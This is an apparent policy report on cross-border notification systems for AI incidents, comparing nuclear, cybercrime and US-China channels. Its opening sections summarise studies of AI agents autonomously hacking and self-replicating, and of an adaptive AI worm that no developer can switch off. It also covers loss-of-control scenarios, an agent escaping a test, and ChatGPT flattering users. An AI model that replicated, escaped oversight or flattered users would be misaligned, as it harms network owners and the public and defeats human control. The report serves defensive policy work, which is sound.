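An AI system that copied itself between computers would probably spread more slowly than Slammer. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could infect a computer with a single message, without waiting for a reply. An AI agent that carries its own model has to move files millions of times larger and work out how to get into each new computer.

Tests on isolated machines support this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy of itself, and a chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), an AI worm released into a closed network of 33 computers reached about 20 of them in a week on average. Its growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential.

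In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues judged that the leading models posed no credible threat of replicating on their own. By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic were warning in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap household devices. They think the doubling time could be days.

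An AI worm might grow about as fast as an epidemic, in which case a 24-hour notification rule would be quite useful, but it is too early to rely on that. If the number of copies doubled every hour, a day would be far too long. Air and colleagues think the main limit on growth would be finding suitable computers to infect, but they did not test this. Both teams also used computers with known weaknesses and no active defences, so real networks should be harder to infect. However, newer models should be better at infecting them.

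The fastest worm that AI makes possible may not contain any AI. Somebody could use a model to find a serious flaw in common software, then write a small conventional worm to exploit it. Halstead and Righetti (2026) study this danger in a GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Their main precedent is WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017 and stopped after seven hours only because its makers had accidentally included a kill switch. In 2025 they surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. The median respondent thought the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple if AI let many more people turn such flaws into weapons. The sample is small, but that scenario seems more likely now than when they answered, because models have become much better at exploiting flaws.

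A sceptic quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks criminals are more likely, for now, to use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. So far this looks right, since the attacks that Britain's NCSC described in November 2026 were faster and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

If a worm doubles every hour or more slowly, detection is likely to be the longest delay. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder. A worm that doubled every two days would grow 32-fold in ten days, and only another 41% if notification took one more day. An alert could save the other victims most of their own ten days, because they would know what to look for. This is a strong argument for sharing the first discovery internationally.

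The alert would have to give different advice from an alert about an older worm. Slammer and WannaCry each relied on flaws chosen in advance, so installing the right fix stopped them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built devises a new approach for each target, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop it from trying others. It also runs on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can switch it off. An alert would therefore have to focus on signs of infection and on general measures, such as separating household devices from the rest of a network.

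### Faults that the developer can withdraw

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's computers. A faulty update can reach all of these users within minutes, and the developer can withdraw it just as quickly.

The closest historical comparison is a failed security update. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its security software, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. The correction travelled just as fast as the fault, but most of the crashed computers couldn't receive it, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Six days later, on 25 July, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the affected software was running again.

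A 24-hour notification rule could not have prevented any of these crashes, but it could have helped with the repairs. In the first hours many people suspected a cyberattack, and criminals soon began to offer fake fixes. Trustworthy information about what had happened and how to repair a computer safely was valuable well after the file was gone.

A faulty AI model should usually be easier to correct, because the developer can replace it without touching anyone else's computer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company took until 28 April to notice the problem and decide what to do, and then about a day to withdraw the update. A warning from another country's regulator might have shortened the three-day delay if users there had complained earlier.

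Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If a coding model has been adding a security flaw to customers' programs for a week, the flaw is still there after the developer fixes the model. The most useful alert would include the dates, a description of the flaw and instructions for checking the programs. A deadline of 24 or even 72 hours is tolerable for such an alert, provided that attackers don't learn of the flaw first. That would be too long for a faulty agent that was making payments or deleting files. Its developer should stop it before alerting anybody.

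### Copies that nobody can recall

With an open-weight model, the irreversible step is the release, and even a perfect 24-hour notification system would not change this.

An alert could still make the model less useful to an attacker. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, companies can fix their software faster. If it gives real help with pathogens, firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully. These measures take weeks or months, so it is best to warn the people responsible for them before the model is released.

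Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a policy of this kind, in which vetted defenders would get a dangerous model four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median forecaster both expected it to reduce the risk, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Under this policy, defenders would be notified of an ability rather than an incident, which depends on the developer testing for that ability before release. A notification deadline that started with the first attack would be of little use to officials.

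### Harm that builds up slowly

Slow social harm, such as a gradual rise in the number of people who become ill through heavy use of chatbots, leaves plenty of time to send a warning, but nobody may notice that one is due. If a chatbot seriously harms 200 people every week, a delay of four weeks means 800 more victims, and each further week adds another 200. Cutting the notification deadline from 72 hours to 24 would spare about 57 people in total. Measuring the harm every month instead of every year could bring the alert forward by many months.

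Slow discovery can also matter more than fast spread, even when the event itself is sudden. The Medicare breach suggests this, since 54 days may have passed before OpenAI found it. In a slow case, an alert can affect whether other countries check their own data and whether the company changes its product, neither of which requires anyone to be on duty at night.

### Acting before there is time to decide

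Only something like Slammer, or a fast AI worm, leaves no time for people to respond to an alert. The usual remedy is to authorise some actions in advance. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms had to be automatic, because no administrator could react in time. A government could also authorise a duty officer to disconnect a ministry's network for an hour without asking the minister. The officer would be too slow to stop Slammer but fast enough to respond to a worm that doubles every hour.

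Plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI system are still at an early stage. Thurnherr finds that very little research deals with what to do once a system is operating outside human control. China has gone further than most countries in its written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

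Zhang and colleagues still consider the preparation underdeveloped. They want developers to commit to particular safety measures that apply once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. These measures are also agreed in advance, and they have the advantage of starting before an incident.

An automatic response needs a precise trigger, and "loss of control" is not yet precise enough to be one. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that officials lack a shared, actionable understanding of the term. The pace of such an event is also uncertain. A 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, suggests that people would lose control "gradually, and then suddenly". If that is right, officials would have most of their time to respond usefully in the gradual phase, when the signs would be too weak to trigger an automatic shutdown. They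 would then need ordinary early warnings as well as emergency powers.

Automatic responses can also do more harm than what they are meant to stop. Network operators could block Slammer with little disruption because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have been worse than the worm. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The rule closed the markets on its first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

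Whether the risk of a false alarm is worth taking depends mostly on how much the harm would grow while people made up their minds. An automatic response is worth its cost if:

cost per alarm < p × c × N₀ × (2^(w/d) − 1)

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, c is the damage per infected computer, and w is the time people would need to decide. The formula assumes that the automatic response stops the spread completely. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, each infection costs $1,000, and 100 computers are infected when the alarm sounds.

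| Doubling time | Time people need to decide | Extra infections if the alarm is real | Highest acceptable cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 700 | $35,000 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 102,300 | $5.1 million |
| 2 days | 10 hours | 16 | About $780 |

If a worm doubles every two days, almost any interruption to a hospital or a bank would do more harm than waiting for a person to decide. If it doubles every hour, the case for acting automatically is strong when the decision would take ten hours and fairly weak when it would take three. A government could therefore avoid many false shutdowns by keeping someone on duty at all hours who is allowed to decide.

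The formula leaves out attackers, who may set off an alarm on purpose. If a certain pattern of traffic automatically disconnected every hospital in a country, a hostile state could disconnect them by imitating the pattern, without a worm. An automatic response should therefore be narrow, brief and easy to reverse. A rule might block one kind of traffic for 15 minutes and alert a duty officer, who would have to renew the block for it to continue. Named people should still decide whether to shut down a widely used model for days.

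The CrowdStrike failure also shows the risk of emergency fixes, since it came from software designed to protect computers quickly. If the company had first sent its file to 1% of customers and waited ten minutes, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Defenders have plenty of time for a ten-minute trial when a worm doubles every hour or every few days. With Slammer, the trial would have lasted as long as the outbreak, so they would have had to test their response before the worm existed.

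## Which other alert systems fit AI incidents better?

Besides the IHR, governments have systems for warning each other about nuclear accidents, computer crime and missile launches, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents. Any of these might suit AI incidents better than the IHR do. Five questions help to compare them: who reports, what triggers a report, what the sender may withhold, how quickly the report must be sent, and who acts on it.

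### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes worked out that the radiation wasn't theirs and asked the Soviet government, which admitted to an accident at about 9 pm. That was nearly 68 hours after the explosion, about four hours less than the IHR timetable allows.

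Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and it took effect a month later. This was unusually fast for a treaty, partly because negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on the same subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. About 130 states have since joined.

The convention requires the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility, or over the company running it, to notify every country that is or may be physically affected, either directly or through the IAEA. This rule suits AI companies better than the IHR's, which puts the duty on the state where the event happens. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, wherever OpenAI's computers were. American officials would still have needed OpenAI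 to tell them first.

The convention covers an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The duty to notify can therefore arise before anyone is harmed. An equivalent rule for AI could cover an agent that has escaped a test and may reach computers abroad, or a stolen model that the thief has not yet used. The convention's weakness is that it doesn't define how significant the effect abroad has to be, so each government judges for itself. An American official might well have decided that a break-in exposing no patient records was insignificant for Australia, and the Australian government would have disagreed.

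A state must give notice of a nuclear accident "forthwith", with no set number of hours to assess it first. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and the state then adds what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures. The state can mark some of this information as confidential. Very little of it would help anyone build a reactor or a bomb, so the nuclear notice is a good precedent for an AI notice that leaves out the method of an attack.

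Nuclear weapons were harder to include. The duty to report covers accidents at any reactor, even one on a submarine, but reporting is optional for other nuclear accidents, including those with weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents anyway. A voluntary clause might be the most that governments would accept for military AI, and it is better than an exclusion because it gives them an established way to report. But it's easy to ignore. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city, while the defence ministry said that levels were normal. Several Russian monitoring stations then stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests.

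The convention's record on civilian accidents is also mixed. When a Slovenian reactor leaked coolant in June 2008, officials warned neighbouring countries promptly but used a form marked as an exercise. In 2011, South Korea complained that Japan had not properly warned it before the operator of the Fukushima plant released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to hurt anyone there. European scientists identified the southern Urals as the most likely source. Russia denied responsibility, and no state has ever reported the accident.

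The ruthenium case gives little reason to expect honest reporting, but other countries at least knew that something had happened, because radiation sets off alarms even in countries that had nothing to do with the accident. An AI agent that copies files from a server may not set off any alarms, so a nuclear-style notification duty for AI would have to rely much more on the developer's own monitoring.

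### Contacts who answer at any hour

Police use a different network, set up under the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. Each member must keep a contact point that the others can reach day and night. About 80 countries belong, including the United States and Australia but not China, Russia or India.

The contacts mainly help with criminal investigations. If Australian police learn that an American company holds evidence of a break-in, they can ask their American counterparts to have the company preserve it. The company then has to keep the data for at least 60 days while the police prepare a formal request. This could be very useful after an AI incident, because companies routinely delete old logs.

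As an alert system, though, the Budapest network has two large gaps. Members may share information without being asked, but they don't have to, and Australia could not have asked about a breach it hadn't noticed. The network also exists for crimes, and the convention, like American law, covers only intentional break-ins, so if a model acted by itself, there may be no crime for the contacts to discuss. A state can also refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests.

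The UN's directory of cyber contacts covers more than crime. UN members agreed on it in 2023, and it opened in May 2024. Each participating government lists a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and the UN's disarmament office periodically checks that they respond. More than 100 states have joined. The directory is open to countries outside the Budapest Convention, so it is probably the nearest thing to a worldwide contact list for a serious AI incident.

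However, the directory only lists contacts. Nobody is required to call, the caller decides what to say, and the person who answers doesn't have to promise anything. Companies can't use it because only governments have access. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to the US government, an American official could have used the directory to reach a technical contact in Canberra, and the warning would not have sat in a public inbox.

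### The channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He described it as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had pressed to revisit the controls. China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

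It accepted within the week. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their accounts as the visit ended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers AI in three sentences. The countries would hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

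The American text is nearly the same except for one term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that an ordinary coding agent is not a super intelligence. Agreed definitions would rule out that argument. Neither text includes Bessent's condition that an incident must affect national security, so the channel may also cover lesser events.

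In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the Americans expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that notice of a serious incident should be swift. The governments had also not announced a date for the November exchange.

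Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks and says AI must stay under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. No trigger, staffing plan or response time seems to have become public since then, though the two governments may have agreed on some in private. The leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

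Agreed criteria for what to report matter more than the communication channel itself. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a frequently cited model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, and urges Trump and Xi to avoid their limitations. The centres operate around the clock, but their staff seldom have to decide whether an event is worth reporting, because arms control agreements specify that in advance. Before testing a long-range missile, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and landing area. AI accidents are unplanned, so officials on an AI channel would have to judge which events to report, and they have no agreed criteria for doing so. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an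 attack.

Calls between China and the United States have also gone unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A leader who is angry, or who wants the other side to worry, may find silence useful. An agreement that a duty officer must acknowledge every AI notice within, say, 15 minutes would help a little, because acknowledging a notice concedes nothing.

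### What a warning is worth between rivals

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American addresses and have to guess, possibly with little time, whether it was an accident or an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports on experts who want a hotline for this kind of incident, a ban on AI in certain nuclear systems, and human control over major cyberattacks.

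A message saying "this was an accident" is weak evidence, because an attacker would say it too. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

P(accident | message) = P(message | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(message)

Assume, purely for illustration, that one such intrusion in five is an accident. The table shows how different messages should change the officials' minds.

| What Chinese officials receive | Chance of this if it was an accident | Chance of this if it was an attack | Chance that it was an accident |
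|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no channel exists | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| A bare assurance, after they complain | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| An early warning with the agent's addresses and a way to remove it | 90% | 2% | 92% |
| Silence, when the channel normally carries such early warnings | 10% | 98% | 2% |

The early warning is convincing because sending it would ruin a real attack. Its contents matter more than the telephone line used to send it, and a government can share most of them without describing how the agent got in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges of this sort.

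The last row should worry supporters of the channel. Once China expects warnings, an accident without one looks more like an attack than it would if the channel didn't exist. Some accidents would happen without warnings, because a developer can take weeks to notice an accident, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. The channel could therefore make some misunderstandings worse unless both countries also require developers to monitor their agents.

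### What Kenya would hear

Even a channel that worked perfectly would connect only two governments. If the escaped agent broke into a Kenyan payment network instead, neither the Chinese nor the American text would require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. The United States might also warn China of a flaw in software that Kenyan banks use, leaving the banks unaware of a flaw known to two governments with large intelligence services. Kenya would still benefit if the channel prevented a conflict between the United States and China, but that wouldn't protect its banks.

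The Medicare breach might not have qualified for such a channel either. It crossed a border between close allies, and nobody would have mistaken it for an act of war. A channel for preventing conflict naturally gives priority to incidents that could start one, but a country whose hospitals depend on foreign AI also needs to hear about smaller incidents.

Linking every pair of the world's 196 countries would take 196 × 195 ÷ 2 = 19,110 channels, most of which would have no use. If the important developers were all in the United States and China, linking those two countries to each other and to everyone else would take 389 channels, and a shared body would need 196. Either number is manageable. There is still no obligation to use the line, but the two governments could create one by adding a sentence that promises to warn any third country an incident may affect. The nuclear convention contains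 such a promise. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that other countries may follow the American and Chinese precedent, and they would have more reason to if that precedent covered them.

### Proposals for a wider system

A wider system could use the national AI safety institutes, the government teams that test advanced models. An article in the online law journal Just Security proposes that these institutes form a rapid response network and share information about incidents within 24 to 48 hours. The proposal is attractive because the institutes' staff understand the technology and many already know each other. Their existing network began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Australia and Kenya, but not China.

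The network is weak because institutes often learn of incidents late. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. If the 48 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, a warning would have reached Australia by 14 August, 27 days before the email. If they had started only when an institute found out, the network would have saved almost no time. Most institutes also can't order a company to hand over its logs or switch off a model, so a regulator or minister would have to act on what the institutes learn.

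Chatham House doubts that binding rules are possible yet and would rather prepare crisis protocols within existing bodies. The history of the nuclear convention supports this quite well, because the IAEA's 1985 guidelines let states write a treaty within months of Chernobyl. But the guidelines were voluntary when the reactor exploded, and they did not get Sweden a warning. Unless governments had also practised using them, prepared protocols would improve the response to a second AI emergency much more than the response to the first.

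The Future Society's objection that reporting is not response applies to all of these plans. Even after receiving a complete and timely notice, a government needs an official who can tell hospitals to disconnect a system, and hospitals that have rehearsed doing so. For nuclear accidents, a second 1986 treaty partly addresses this problem by allowing states to ask one another and the IAEA for help. The cross-border expert teams that Chatham House proposes would play a similar role for AI.

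Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, wants a hotline for AI incidents. The original hotline, between Washington and Moscow, was set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. Hotlines work well for a few people who must decide something together very quickly, but poorly for sending practical instructions to 190 governments, such as which passwords to change. Somebody also still has to notice the incident and judge it serious enough to contact a president.

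Britain has made the broadest proposal. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four parts are disclosure of AI risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the network of institutes. But the compact has no text yet, so the five questions can't be answered for it. The G20 also has no permanent staff to receive reports, so Britain would have to find another organisation to do that.

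The American government is an obstacle to any global agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed worldwide rules that could constrain AI. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January. But an agreement to warn other countries constrains a developer far less than a limit on what it may build, and Trump has already accepted such an agreement with China. A notification duty may therefore have the best chance of any part of the compact, particularly if Britain negotiates it separately.

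### One system or several?

There is a good case for combining these systems, because each does work the others can't easily do. The police contacts can preserve a company's logs, the institutes can examine its model, and the American and Chinese governments can reassure each other. Having several channels also protects against the failure of any one of them. If four independent channels each fail one time in ten, all four fail together only one time in 10,000.

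That calculation assumes somebody uses all four channels. In practice, an official who knows of other channels may assume a colleague has already sent the warning. Suppose a single responsible officer would send it 95% of the time, while each of four officers sharing the job would send it 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four sends it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, which is lower than the single officer's 95%.

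This could easily happen with the American and Chinese arrangements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, on the same visit that produced the AI channel, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. If an AI agent got into a Chinese defence network, American officials could reasonably disagree about whether to use the AI channel, the military one or an ordinary diplomatic call, and lose the first hour deciding. The receiving side can have the same trouble. Australia did when passing on OpenAI's email, even though every agency involved belonged to the same government.

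A serious radiation accident concerns many international bodies, including the IAEA, WHO, and those for food and weather. They have a joint plan that assigns each body's role, and the IAEA coordinates it. An alert system for AI incidents could follow the same principle by making one office in the developer's home state responsible for sending the warning and one office in every country responsible for receiving it. The specialised channels would get copies. An official who had already called Beijing would still have to send the general notice, and the sending office alone would be responsible for any failure to do so.

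The nuclear convention fits AI best on who reports and how soon, because it makes the country that controls the dangerous activity responsible for reporting and covers accidents before they do harm. It is weaker than the IHR at dealing with a government that keeps quiet, since the IHR lets WHO use unofficial reports and demand a reply within 24 hours. The cyber networks provide contacts, and the channel between the United States and China includes the two governments whose participation matters most.

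| System | Who reports | What triggers the report | What the sender may withhold | How fast | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | The state where the event happens | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | Little in law; WHO limits who sees the rest | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | WHO and national health officials |
| Nuclear convention | The state with control over the facility | A release, actual or likely, that could matter abroad | Weapons accidents | At once | Affected states, with help from the IAEA |
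| Budapest network | Police who need help or choose to share | A suspected crime | Anything that would harm essential interests | Contacts at any hour, but no deadline for a warning | Police in the other country |
| UN cyber directory | Any government that chooses to | Nothing specific | Everything | No deadline | Diplomats and technical response teams |
| US–China channel | Either government, about its own models | A "serious" incident, with no public definition | Not public | Promptly, with no public deadline | Not public |
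| Network of AI institutes (proposed) | National institutes, if companies tell them | An AI incident | Whatever national law keeps secret | 24–48 hours | Institutes advise; regulators and ministers decide |
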